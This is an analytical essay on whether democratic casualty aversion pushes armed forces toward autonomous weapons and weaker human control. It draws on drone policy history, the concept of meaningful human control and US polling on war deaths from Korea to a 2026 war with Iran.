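# Casualty Aversion and Human Control over Autonomous Weapons

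## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Casualty aversion is reluctance to accept deaths and injuries among one's own soldiers. Voters, politicians and officers can all feel it. Many political scientists think it is unusually strong in democracies. Some also expect that armed forces, in trying to keep soldiers alive, will replace them with machines and then let the machines fire with less and less human supervision.

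Three aircraft illustrate the link this view draws between casualty aversion and human control. In *Killer drones* (2012), the political scientists Sauer and Schörnig write that NATO pilots in the air war over the former Yugoslavia had to stay above a minimum height to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. The Reaper, an armed drone that a crew flies from the ground, can circle over a target for hours, and nobody on board dies if it is shot down. Its crew still chooses the targets. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, reproduces a 2012 government statement to Parliament that British Reapers fired only on the crew's command, under the same rules of engagement as crewed aircraft. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radar transmitters after launch and attacks one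 that it finds, without anyone approving that particular target.

Casualty aversion easily explains the change from the jet to the Reaper, which takes a pilot out of danger. It is much less obvious whether it explains the change from the Reaper to the Harpy, which takes a person out of the decision but makes no pilot safer, because neither machine carries one.

### Remote control, autonomy and the loop

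Force protection means any measure that reduces the danger to one's own troops, such as flying higher or sending a robot to defuse a bomb. A remote-controlled weapon, such as the Reaper, is uncrewed, and a person chooses and attacks its targets from a distance. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's and does not depend on how intelligent the weapon is. The fairly simple Harpy arguably qualifies, while a much more intelligent drone does not if an operator picks each target.

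Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop can watch and stop attacks, and a person out of the loop can do neither once the weapon is active.

These labels describe how an army uses a weapon as much as how an engineer built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a less clear case. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, notes that its maker, STM, once advertised autonomous and manual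 modes. After a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it autonomously, STM insisted that an operator performs its missions in full. An army could remove the human decision from weapons like these by changing its orders, without buying anything new, so procurement records alone will not show how much control remains.

Weapons that finish an attack alone are also hard to classify. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal. This is last-stage autonomy, in which software steers the drone over the final stretch, usually after a person has chosen the target. The Pentagon would normally call such a weapon semi-autonomous, a category that also covers attacks on a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. In a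 hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's definition does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

The definition may be changing. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, which contains the definition, within 90 days. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect human judgment if the revision sped up fielding or reduced testing.

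### What makes human control meaningful

We learn little about what the people in the loop understand or can do by counting them. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from this problem. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it in the 2013 paper on British policy. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. According to the note, this would be legal if the system could properly apply the laws of war. Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" meant little until someone specified what the human had to know and do.

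Its answer developed over three years. In Article 36 (2016), a background paper for treaty talks in Geneva, the group starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without any real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. From these the group derives its requirements:

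- The technology must be predictable, reliable and open to understanding by its users.
- The user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, including any civilians there.
- A person must make a timely judgment, with the possibility of stepping in afterwards.
- People must answer for the result, including those who built and maintain the system as well as the commander.

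In short, control takes understanding, time, the power to intervene, and responsibility.

By this standard, a person can be in the loop and have almost no control, or be out of it and retain a fair amount. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) discusses sensor-fused shells, an existing kind of artillery munition. A commander fires one over a chosen area, its sensors search for something like the heat of a tank engine, and it strikes the first match. After firing, the commander cannot choose which object it hits, but may know well enough what is there if the area is small and the time short. With a larger area or a longer time, the heat signature might belong to a tractor or a school bus.

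Critics call the word "meaningful" vague. Article 36 replies that any substitute, such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", leaves the same question open, and UNIDIR points out that the laws of war already use undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a reasonable defence of the phrase as a basis for negotiation, and forty-two states endorsed it in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The phrase is less useful for measuring control, since two observers can watch the same operator and disagree about whether the standard is met. The United States uses even looser language. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the text of Directive 3000.09, requires designs that permit "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 official paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible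 term.

### Sauer and Schörnig's argument

Sauer and Schörnig make the fullest theoretical case for a link between democracy and uncrewed weapons. They begin with Immanuel Kant's 1795 argument that citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will be very cautious about starting one. Later scholars drew on this idea to explain why democracies almost never fight each other. Sauer and Schörnig think the optimists among them read too much into Kant. Cautious citizens weigh what they stand to lose, and they may well choose war if they expect to lose few lives and little money. The interests that restrain a democracy can therefore also make it more aggressive, particularly towards states that are not democracies.

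One of those interests is keeping defence spending low, because elected leaders gain more from spending on public services than on arms. Sauer and Schörnig grant this largely for the sake of argument and acknowledge that it looks odd given the history of American military budgets.

Their case on casualties is stronger. They argue that deaths reduce public support and so threaten leaders, above all in wars of choice, which states fight for aims short of national survival. They also argue, on moral grounds, that a political order founded on individual rights should place a high value on each soldier's life.

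Democracies also tend to take the laws of war seriously. They accept that armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep force in proportion, and be able to say who was responsible. Sauer and Schörnig, citing earlier research, add that this restraint lasts only while victory and low losses among a democracy's own troops look assured. When protecting enemy civilians conflicts with protecting their own soldiers, democracies put their soldiers first.

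If deaths rise without visible progress, a government fighting a war of choice may halt operations to prevent more of them and so never finish the mission. Schörnig calls this the "casualty trap". To limit its own losses, the government can hire private contractors, or rely on air power and local fighters, but both have a mixed record. It can also bombard from a distance, which spares its soldiers but kills civilians. The armed drone seems to solve all these problems. It looks cheaper than a jet, puts no pilot at risk, and can fly low and wait for the right moment to strike. This apparent solution is the "silver bullet" in the paper's subtitle.

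Sauer and Schörnig doubt that drones are a silver bullet. They cite a report that a single Predator or Reaper can need as many as 170 people to launch, fly, recover and repair it and to handle its imagery, which suggests that drones may not be cheap to operate. But their explanation only requires that decision-makers believe in the advantages. It is deliberately broad and sets aside why any particular government bought any particular weapon, so the paper offers a plausible motive but little proof that it influenced anyone's decisions.

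The argument depends on casualties until it turns to autonomy. Sauer and Schörnig write that "autonomy begets autonomy" because decisions in automated war will come so fast that any remaining human involvement puts an army at an unacceptable disadvantage. Operators who were pilots in the loop become supervisors on the loop, each watching several drones, and eventually the pace excludes them altogether. The incentive to field autonomous weapons will be "overwhelming". This part of the argument rests on speed, so it would apply equally to a dictatorship that cared nothing for its soldiers, provided it faced a fast enough enemy.

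The two halves of the claim seem to describe different wars. The casualty argument applies mainly to wars of choice against weaker opponents. A drone's great attraction in these wars is that it can wait for hours, so the army using it has little need to decide in milliseconds. UNIDIR places the problem of machine speed in conflicts between opponents with roughly equal technology. Such a war may well be fought for national survival, and Sauer and Schörnig themselves say that democratic publics will tolerate heavy losses in that kind of war.

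None of this refutes the claim. Casualty aversion might lead militaries to adopt remote control, which might then create its own reasons for autonomy. A drone that depends on a radio link can be jammed, and UNIDIR lists jamming separately from speed as a pressure toward autonomy. Casualty aversion would then be a distant cause of autonomy and enemy jamming the immediate one. Or the need for speed and the need to avoid casualties might coincide, as when a missile is seconds from a ship and a slow decision would kill the crew. Sauer and Schörnig mention Phalanx, an automatic gun against incoming missiles, as an existing autonomous weapon, though they do not use it to link casualty aversion to autonomy.

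### Four links

The full claim depends on four conditions, any of which could fail even if the others hold. Publics or leaders must be averse to casualties, and this aversion must affect which weapons armed forces buy. It must also favour autonomy over remote control, not just machines over soldiers. Autonomy introduced for this reason must then weaken the control people actually have.

*Publics or leaders are casualty-averse.* Steady public support through mounting deaths in a war of choice would be evidence against this, and there is plenty of polling to check. Polls alone cannot settle the question, because a government that calls off an operation for fear of the voters is casualty-averse even if the voters would have forgiven it. Leaders who knowingly accept heavy losses in such wars, with little fear of the consequences, would be stronger evidence against the claim. Since the claim is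 that democracies are *unusually* averse, finding that autocratic leaders are equally averse would also weaken it.

*Casualty aversion shapes which weapons armed forces buy.* Rich countries, many of which are democracies, might instead buy advanced weapons simply because they can afford them. Sauer and Schörnig respond with the example of the Comanche, a fast, stealthy helicopter that the US Army cancelled in 2004 while turning to slower, less advanced drones. This shows that armies do not simply buy the best technology on offer, but the Army may have chosen drones for their price rather than to protect pilots. The claim would be weaker if records of such decisions dealt mainly with cost and endurance and barely mentioned crew safety. Similar purchases by states that tolerate heavy losses would also weaken it, although two governments can buy the same drone for different reasons.

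For the claim to hold, casualty aversion must favour autonomy over remote control. Sauer and Schörnig leave this link open. It fails wherever remote control already keeps soldiers just as safe and an army adopts autonomy anyway, to beat jamming, react faster or use fewer operators. It holds where requiring a human decision gets soldiers killed, as with the ship's crew under missile attack. Another case would be an operator who has to stay within range of enemy fire to keep a drone connected.

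*Autonomy introduced this way weakens real control.* Bode's study of air defence systems gives grounds for concern even where a person remains in or on the loop. Operators have too little to do and then suddenly too much, they struggle to follow what a complex system is doing, and they often have only a couple of seconds to decide. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the stronger claim that on-the-loop supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Evidence against this would be autonomous weapons whose users limit the area, time and type of target so tightly that a commander still understands what will happen and can call off the attack.

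Human control can also weaken without autonomous weapons. Decision-support software proposes targets, but a person still approves every strike. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. If an army adopted such software to strike more targets rather than to protect its troops, casualty aversion would not be the cause of the resulting loss of control.

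## Do democratic publics refuse to accept military deaths?

Nearly all the research on this question concerns Americans, who have fought several long wars since 1945 and answered opinion polls throughout them. Voters in other democracies may well react differently to military deaths.

### Support and the logarithm of casualties

In 1971 the political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars. Support for each war started high and then declined with the logarithm of American casualties, a count that includes the wounded as well as the dead. The curve was remarkably similar for both wars. As a formula:

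S = a − b × log₁₀(C)

S is the percentage of people who support the war, and C is the number of casualties so far. The constant a sets the starting level of support, and b is the number of percentage points support falls each time casualties grow tenfold. In Mueller's data, b is about 15.

Suppose a is 95. After 100 casualties, the logarithm of C is 2, so support is 95 − 30 = 65 percent. It falls to 50 percent after 1,000 casualties and 35 percent after 10,000. The first 15-point fall took 900 more casualties and the second took 9,000, so the average casualty reduced support ten times as much during the first fall. Mueller's explanation was that people who are weakly committed to a war turn against it early, after small losses, and the remaining supporters do so only after very large ones. If so, a government that wants to maintain public support for a war should worry most about the first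 few hundred casualties.

Mueller's formula ties support for a war to total casualties, which can only rise, so it only allows support to fall. Anything else that builds up during a long war, such as expense or weariness, would produce much the same curve. In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Gartner and Segura reanalyzed Mueller's data and found that recent losses also matter, at least while losses are accelerating.

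The Korean War shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of casualties. In August 1950, 66 percent of Americans supported the war, but by December only 39 percent did. In between, China had entered the war and driven the American-led forces back. Casualties rose steeply, which fits Mueller's account, but hopes of a quick victory collapsed at the same time. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) tried to separate the two explanations using rare surveys from the Korean and Vietnam wars that asked about the chances of victory. They found that the prospect of victory affected support.

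### Stakes and success

Nearly 300,000 Americans died in battle in the Second World War without a comparable collapse in public support. In *Casualties and Consensus* (1996), RAND analyst Eric Larson compared that war with Korea, Vietnam, Panama, the Gulf War and Somalia. RAND is an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces. Larson found that support depended on what people thought was at stake, how likely they thought success was, and how many deaths they expected. Leaders influenced all of these beliefs. According to the study, most Americans think only an important cause with good prospects justifies soldiers' deaths, and they look to their leaders to judge which causes qualify.

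Larson and Savych's *American Public Support for U.S. Military Operations from Mogadishu to Baghdad* later combined findings from about 100 surveys and found that the perceived importance of the stakes was the key belief predicting support. According to RAND's *Americans Will Back Military Action Overseas* (2005), Americans were far more willing to send ground troops and accept casualties in the campaigns after the September 11, 2001 attacks than in any operation of the 1990s. Such a large change within a few years makes it unlikely that refusing to accept military deaths is a fixed trait of democracies.

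Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) reanalysed published polls on the Iraq war and ran a series of their own about attitudes to casualties. They found in *Success Matters* that people's tolerance for deaths depended on a combination of whether they thought the war was right and whether they expected it to succeed, and that expected success mattered more. For the reanalysis they split the war into the invasion, the occupation up to the handover of sovereignty in June 2004, and the period after the handover. Deaths damaged President Bush's approval during the occupation, but much less clearly after the handover, even though the American death toll passed 1,000 in September 2004. Bush won re-election that November, although some scholars think the war nearly cost him the presidency.

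Klarevas (2006), in *Correspondence*, called this division into phases artificial. The complaint is serious, because researchers who choose the break points after the event can often find one period when casualties matter and another when they do not. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since someone who has turned against a war may decide for that reason that it is failing, and researchers cannot tell from a single poll which opinion came first.

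Mueller's formula also fit Iraq poorly, at least if b is supposed to stay the same from war to war. Mueller wrote in 2005 that, casualty for casualty, support had fallen far more quickly than in Korea or Vietnam. He attributed this mainly to Americans placing a lower value on the stakes in Iraq, which brings him fairly close to Larson. Deaths reduce support at a rate that depends on what people think the deaths are for.

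In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen examined whether public tolerance for military deaths depends on who dies. They matched American war dead to their home towns and found that, from the Korean War onwards, communities with lower incomes and less education had suffered a disproportionate share of the losses. In survey experiments, people who learned of this inequality accepted fewer deaths in future missions than people who were told that rich and poor shared the losses equally. Many Americans do not know about the inequality, so some of the tolerance that polls measure may rest on a mistaken belief that the losses are shared fairly.

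### How many deaths would be acceptable?

In the late 1990s Feaver and Gelpi put the question directly to three groups: military officers, influential civilians, and the general public. They described several missions and asked for the highest number of American military deaths that would be acceptable to achieve each goal. The average answers were:

| Mission | Officers | Civilian elite | General public |
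|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a democratic government in Congo | 284 | 484 | 6,861 |
| Prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction | 6,016 | 19,045 | 29,853 |
| Defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 17,425 | 17,554 | 20,172 |

The public gave a higher number of acceptable deaths than military officers or civilian leaders did every time. Yet officers and civilian leaders overwhelmingly agreed that the American public would rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. Feaver and Gelpi concluded that both groups had misjudged the public. The History News Network quotes them describing the public as "defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic".

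The evidence for Congo strongly supports the view that leaders and officers are more casualty-averse than voters, since the public's figure for acceptable deaths is 24 times the officers'. For Iraq it is about five times, and for Taiwan the two figures are nearly the same. Officers will apparently accept heavy losses to defend Taiwan but almost none to prop up a government in central Africa. This is close to what Sauer and Schörnig would expect, since they think casualty aversion matters mostly in wars of choice. But the aversion here is among professionals, whereas their argument starts with citizens.

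These numbers are averages, though, so a few enormous answers can inflate them. Officers also know more about how many lives missions are likely to take. An officer who imagines stabilising Congo presumably pictures a small operation in which 6,861 deaths would mean that something had gone terribly wrong, while a civilian without that knowledge may just pick a number. Part of the gap may therefore reflect expertise rather than a greater reluctance to lose soldiers.

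The biggest problem is that the question's wording, deaths acceptable "to achieve this goal", assumes success. Nobody can promise success in a real war, and if Feaver and his colleagues are right about Iraq, tolerance for deaths depends on it more than on anything else. The survey therefore measures how many deaths people would accept for a guaranteed victory, which is probably far more than they would accept for an uncertain one.

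### Somalia, 1993

American politicians and officers who believed the public would not accept losses usually had Somalia in mind. US troops had arrived in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine. By the following summer they were hunting a warlord, Mohamed Farah Aidid. On October 3, 1993, a raid in Mogadishu to capture his aides went wrong, and 18 American soldiers died. Television showed a crowd dragging an American's body through the streets. Within days President Clinton announced that the troops would leave by the end of March. Osama bin Laden later cited the withdrawal as evidence that Americans could not bear losses.

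The timing complicates this story, because support had already dropped a long way before the battle, as a mission to feed people turned into a manhunt. In September, Congress had called on Clinton to explain the mission and seek congressional approval for it by mid-November. After the battle, many Americans told pollsters that they wanted to hit back, or at least recover a captured pilot, before leaving, and Clinton initially sent reinforcements.

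Still, the 18 deaths surely hastened the end of the mission. It had low stakes, a changed purpose and no obvious route to success, so casualty aversion in general and Larson's more conditional version can both explain the result. Nobody knows how voters would have reacted if Clinton had defended the mission and pressed on. The case is much clearer evidence about politicians, because a president ended an operation after losses that were tiny by the standards of Korea or Vietnam, without finding out what the public would have accepted.

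### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader. The war that followed is the best recent test of these theories, because American losses stayed low, yet Americans intensely disliked the war.

By late April, 61 percent of Americans called the use of force against Iran a mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll* (2026) compares this with two earlier wars. In 1971, when 61 percent said the same of Vietnam, more than 50,000 Americans had died there. In 2006, when 59 percent said it of Iraq, the toll was about 2,400. The toll in Iran was 13. The Vietnam toll was about three and a half tenfold steps higher, so Mueller's 15 points per step would imply a gap of more than 50 points between Iran and Vietnam, but the two percentages were the same.

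Much of the opposition came before the public knew of any deaths. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed before the military announced its first casualties, only 27 percent approved of the strikes and 29 percent were unsure. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed polls from the first two months and found no surge of support for the president like those that often follow the start of a war. By contrast, about 70 percent of Americans backed the Iraq war in its early months. Most majority attitudes formed almost immediately. About 59 percent thought that Iran had posed no imminent military threat, and only 27 percent believed that the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy first.

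The starting level, Mueller's a, was therefore very low, which his formula does not explain. His b fits the later decline better. In mid-March the American toll stood at seven dead and 140 wounded. By July it was 18 dead and 624 wounded, according to *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026). By Mueller's formula, that increase, a little over fourfold, should lower support by about ten points. Support in Quinnipiac's polls did fall ten points, from 40 percent in early March to 30 percent in late July. But Reuters/Ipsos found a fall of only four points, from 37 to 33 percent, according to *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war* (Erickson and Lange, 2026). The match with Quinnipiac may be luck. Petrol prices also rose over the same months, and in a March survey by the Pew Research Center they worried Americans more than any other possible outcome, although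 majorities also worried about large numbers of military casualties.

The polls that asked about casualties directly are the best evidence for a real aversion. SSRS's *What do Americans think about the U.S. war with Iran* (2026) covers a Washington Post poll of 1,005 adults from March 6 to 9. The Daily Herald reported that 63 percent called the number of casualties unacceptable and 37 percent acceptable. For the first three months after the invasion of Iraq, majorities had called the losses acceptable. Yet SSRS also found that opposition to the strikes on Iran had fallen since they began. People who opposed the war for other reasons may have called seven deaths unacceptable because they saw no good reason for any.

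This result also looks very different from that of Feaver and Gelpi's survey. In the late 1990s the average American would supposedly have accepted almost 30,000 deaths to keep weapons of mass destruction out of Iraqi hands. In 2026 the president said he was fighting to keep a nuclear weapon out of Iranian hands, and nearly two-thirds objected to seven deaths. This is surely partly because hypothetical deaths are easier to accept than real ones, but the survey's assumption of success matters too. In late April 2026, 65 percent of Americans lacked confidence that a deal to end the war would stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, and fewer than two in ten thought American actions had succeeded so far.

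The fighting flared up again in July, and more Americans died. Here & Now's *U.S. military losses deepen disapproval of war in Iran* (2026) attributed growing disapproval of the war to the deaths, and Ramsay and Gallagher note that Trump's approval began to drop again late that month. But Erickson and Lange reported a three-point rise in his approval, to 37 percent, and AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) put approval of his handling of Iran at roughly 30 percent, little changed since June. These shifts are too small, and the polls too noisy, to show much about how the July deaths affected public opinion.

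Party loyalty made far more difference. In July YouGov's *MAGA Republicans still support Iran war* (2026) reported that 77 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's movement thought going to war was the right decision, compared with 5 percent of Democrats, although both groups had seen the same death toll. In the poll taken before the first deaths, according to KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran*, 42 percent of Republicans said that harm to American troops would make them less likely to support the campaign. At that point 55 percent of Republicans approved of the strikes. In July, after 18 deaths, 63 percent called the war the right decision. The questions differ, so this does not prove that Republican support grew, but there is little sign of the collapse that their earlier answers suggested. This fits Larson's point about leaders, except that in a polarised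 country each leader persuades mainly one side.

Ramsay and Gallagher put opposition to sending ground troops into Iran at around two-thirds, with individual polls ranging from 60 to 78 percent. Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* puts it at 62 percent, with even Republicans split almost evenly. An invasion would have meant many more deaths, but also a longer war with wider aims, and the polls do not show which of these prospects respondents minded most.

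In *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, Hurley (2026), who teaches a course on war and public opinion at Georgetown University, blames the war's low public support on the way it began. The administration made no sustained case for the war beforehand and offered five aims that did not fit together, from destroying missiles to encouraging an uprising. She found that opinion barely shifted with events on the battlefield. These findings fit the theories that stress stakes, success and leadership, but they don't help much in choosing between them, because the war did badly on all three.

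The Iran war shows that protecting soldiers does not guarantee public support. The United States fought mainly from the air and lost very few people by historical standards, but the public still turned against the war. In November, 71 percent wanted Congress to pass legislation ending it (Lange, 2026, *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*). Low casualties may still help a popular war stay popular for longer.

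### Whose aversion matters?

The first link in the claim therefore holds conditionally. American voters do care about military deaths, and they tolerate fewer when they doubt the cause or expect to lose, but they will accept a great many in a war they believe in. Officers' tolerance seems to depend even more on the mission. This evidence does not show that democracies are *unusually* averse to casualties, because it does not compare them with other kinds of government.

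Leaders' beliefs about voters may affect the choice of weapons more than voters' actual views do. A president who expects a backlash will act to prevent it, so nobody finds out whether it would have come, and a mistaken belief can survive for decades. Attributing casualty aversion to the public also gives politicians and officers a respectable way to express their own. In March 2026 Trump told reporters, "I'm not putting troops anywhere." In August The Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted an analyst who thought that Trump was pursuing ambitious goals in Iran while trying to limit American casualties and the political damage from them. If the analyst is right, fear of casualties was shaping how the United States fought, regardless of how much each death affected the polls.

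The belief that democratic publics refuse to accept military deaths may not be far wrong. Feaver and Gelpi showed that elites underestimate how many deaths the public will accept for a worthwhile goal that the armed forces achieve. But a president deciding on a war cannot know whether it will succeed or whether the public will still value the goal a year later, so it is sensible to plan for a public that will not tolerate many deaths.

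Planning for a public that won't accept heavy losses makes even more sense for the people who buy weapons, because they choose a drone or missile defence system years before anyone knows which war it will be used in. They cannot count on a war like the Second World War, in which the public would forgive heavy losses, so they have reason to prepare for one like Somalia. Voters' aversion to casualties can therefore create a steady demand for equipment that keeps soldiers out of danger, even though the aversion itself comes and goes. A remote-controlled aircraft meets that demand while a person still chooses every target.

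## What did the American drone wars do to human control?

In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo, where they were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes. In *Kosovo After-Action Review*, his joint testimony with the US defence secretary, General Shelton (1999) reported 78 days of operations, more than 38,000 combat sorties and no allied combat casualties. Serbian gunners shot down two American jets, but rescue teams reached both pilots. Fifteen uncrewed aircraft were also lost, and nobody had to risk their life to rescue a pilot from them.

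NATO's goal was to destroy key Serbian targets with minimal casualties among allied forces or civilians, according to *Kosovo*, a report for Congress (Best 1999). Protecting pilots could conflict with protecting civilians. Pilots mostly bombed from about 15,000 feet, where they were relatively safe. On April 14 they attacked a column of vehicles near Djakovica that they took for a military convoy, and killed about 70 refugees. People chose the targets in that attack, but from that height it was hard to tell a tractor from an army truck.

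E-International Relations' *The Remote Warfare Paradox* describes the Kosovo war as the first riskless war in history, though it was riskless only for NATO. It cites the sociologist Martin Shaw, who argued that Western democracies transfer the risks of war from their own soldiers to others. Risk transfer means protecting one's own troops in ways that increase the danger to others, often civilians.

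### The Warner mandate

John Warner, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted uncrewed systems to replace a third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years. He told the defence secretary this at a budget hearing, Inside Defense reported. In an interview quoted in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), Warner compared the American dead of the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam with "zero combat deaths in Kosovo", and concluded that the country would never again permit losses on the old scale. "So what do you do? You move toward the unmanned type of military vehicle", he said. He said the driving force was a culture in which people accept soldiers going to war but say, "don't let any of them get hurt."

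Warner argued plainly that casualty aversion should decide which weapons a country buys. He also expressed the belief about the public that Feaver and Gelpi found among American elites in the same period. He inferred that belief from one short war that NATO won, and offered no polling to support it.

Even so, Warner also thought advanced technology would attract recruits, and his allies had other reasons. The Army's head of procurement liked the idea because an uncrewed vehicle needs much less armour, and a lighter army can reach a distant war sooner. Boeing was developing an uncrewed aircraft that could bomb the same air defence site repeatedly before the enemy could repair it. People who cared little about casualties could have supported the plan for these reasons.

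Warner presented the bill to the Senate on June 6, 2000, the anniversary of D-Day. He spoke of the 1,400 Americans who died on the French beaches, then of the air war without combat casualties (Congressional Record, 2000). "Limiting the risk to military personnel is an important goal," he said. The bill added $246.3 million for "remotely controlled" combat vehicles in the air and on the ground. When Warner brought the final version to the floor on October 12, the sum was $146.0 million (Congressional Record, 2000).

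Section 220 of the resulting act, the defence authorisation for fiscal 2001, set the goal of making a third of the aircraft that strike deep inside enemy territory uncrewed by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The act specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology". Nobody in this debate seems to have thought that saving pilots required taking the decision to fire away from a person. Warner's chief committee aide described a two-seat version of the F-22 fighter in which the second crew member would steer an uncrewed companion plane and fire its weapons.

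The armed forces missed both targets. In the air, every American bomber still carried a crew in 2010. The Pentagon's main candidate for meeting the air target was a purpose-built uncrewed combat aircraft. Tirpak (2002) reported that the Air Force kept adding missions and range to it, which made the planned version more complex, costlier and a third larger, until it threatened to compete with the crewed F-35 for money. According to the White House, the Pentagon's 2005 defence review restructured the programme and called for a carrier-based aircraft instead. *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), a post on Military.com, dates the cancellation of the joint programme to early 2006. The Navy landed the programme's successor, the X-47B, on a carrier in 2013, but then decided that it needed a drone for refuelling other aircraft.

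The ground target fared no better. In the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007), it had shrunk from a third of all ground combat vehicles to a third of those in one Army programme, Future Combat Systems, which the Pentagon cancelled two years later. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, by then in charge of Army procurement, called the original goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult. Robots were used more narrowly, against roadside bombs, and by October 2006 they had dealt with more than 11,000 bombs and suspected bombs. This work protected troops but involved no decision to shoot anyone.

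Yet American drones multiplied while Warner's targets were failing. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* reports that Pentagon spending on them rose from $284 million in fiscal 2000 to $2.1 billion in fiscal 2005. Much of the growth served the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The drones that became famous there, the Predator and the larger Reaper, were slow propeller planes that a serious air defence could easily shoot down, very different from the deep-strike bombers that Congress had asked for.

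### Force protection against faster strikes

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a 2025 book and a podcast of the same name, Schneider and MacDonald examine why the United States ended up with these drones and not others. They trace the question to interviews with Marines who called in air strikes. The Marines distrusted aircraft flown from thousands of miles away, especially when the bombs would land close to their own positions. But one of them said uncrewed weapons were inevitable whether they liked them or not.

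The political scientists Schneider and MacDonald argue that the American turn to drones was not inevitable. Better technology made drones possible, they say, but it does not explain why the country bought remote-controlled aircraft instead of more long-range missiles, or why it neglected sea mines. Technology is an even weaker explanation for why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, took the lead. They argue that officials acted on beliefs about war, and that two of these beliefs led to competing demands for money.

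One belief, which grew out of the Vietnam War, was that the American public will not accept losses, so machines should replace soldiers on the battlefield. The other was that warfare changes in sudden leaps and that whoever exploits the next one first will win. Its best-known advocate was Andrew Marshall, who for decades ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studied long-term military competition. People who held this view wanted above all to shorten the time between finding a target and destroying it.

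According to *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review by the political scientist Wes Hutto in Strategic Studies Quarterly, believers in military revolutions had the most influence after the 1991 Gulf War, in which cruise missiles had made a strong impression. The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the wars that followed shifted investment towards drones that offered precision and kept Americans out of danger. Schneider and MacDonald, whose book Hutto reviews, regret this shift because they think it left the country short of missiles, mines and robust communications for a war against an opponent as strong as China.

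The two beliefs have very different implications for human control. Moving pilots to the ground is enough to protect them, but someone who wants faster strikes has a reason to reduce the time people spend deliberating. If Schneider and MacDonald are right, then for about twenty years casualty aversion diverted money from the school of thought more likely to remove people from the decision. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about democracies and autonomous weapons.

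Hutto finds the causal process in Schneider and MacDonald's account "somewhat ambiguous". They give much of the credit to individuals who championed a technology at the right moment, but in his reading the wars mattered more, and champions failed when their favourite weapon did not suit the current war. His objection has some force, because a commander looking for a few insurgents in a large province wants an aircraft that can watch one house all day, whatever the commander believes about voters and casualties.

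Robert Coventry reviewed the book in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2026). He finds the belief in casualty aversion a persuasive explanation but complains that the book almost ignores the CIA. Because the agency pioneered the Predator, he thinks the book doesn't test its theory on the most promising case.

The omission matters because the CIA's original problem was largely one of speed. In 2000 the agency flew unarmed Predators over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, and one of them probably filmed him. The available weapon was a cruise missile launched from a submarine, which would have taken hours to prepare and arrive. Putting a missile on the drone removed that delay. It also spared the president from having to send a commando team, so the armed Predator suited both camps. The Pentagon's review of the Kosovo war had likewise praised the absence of casualties and called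 for less delay between detecting a target and attacking it.

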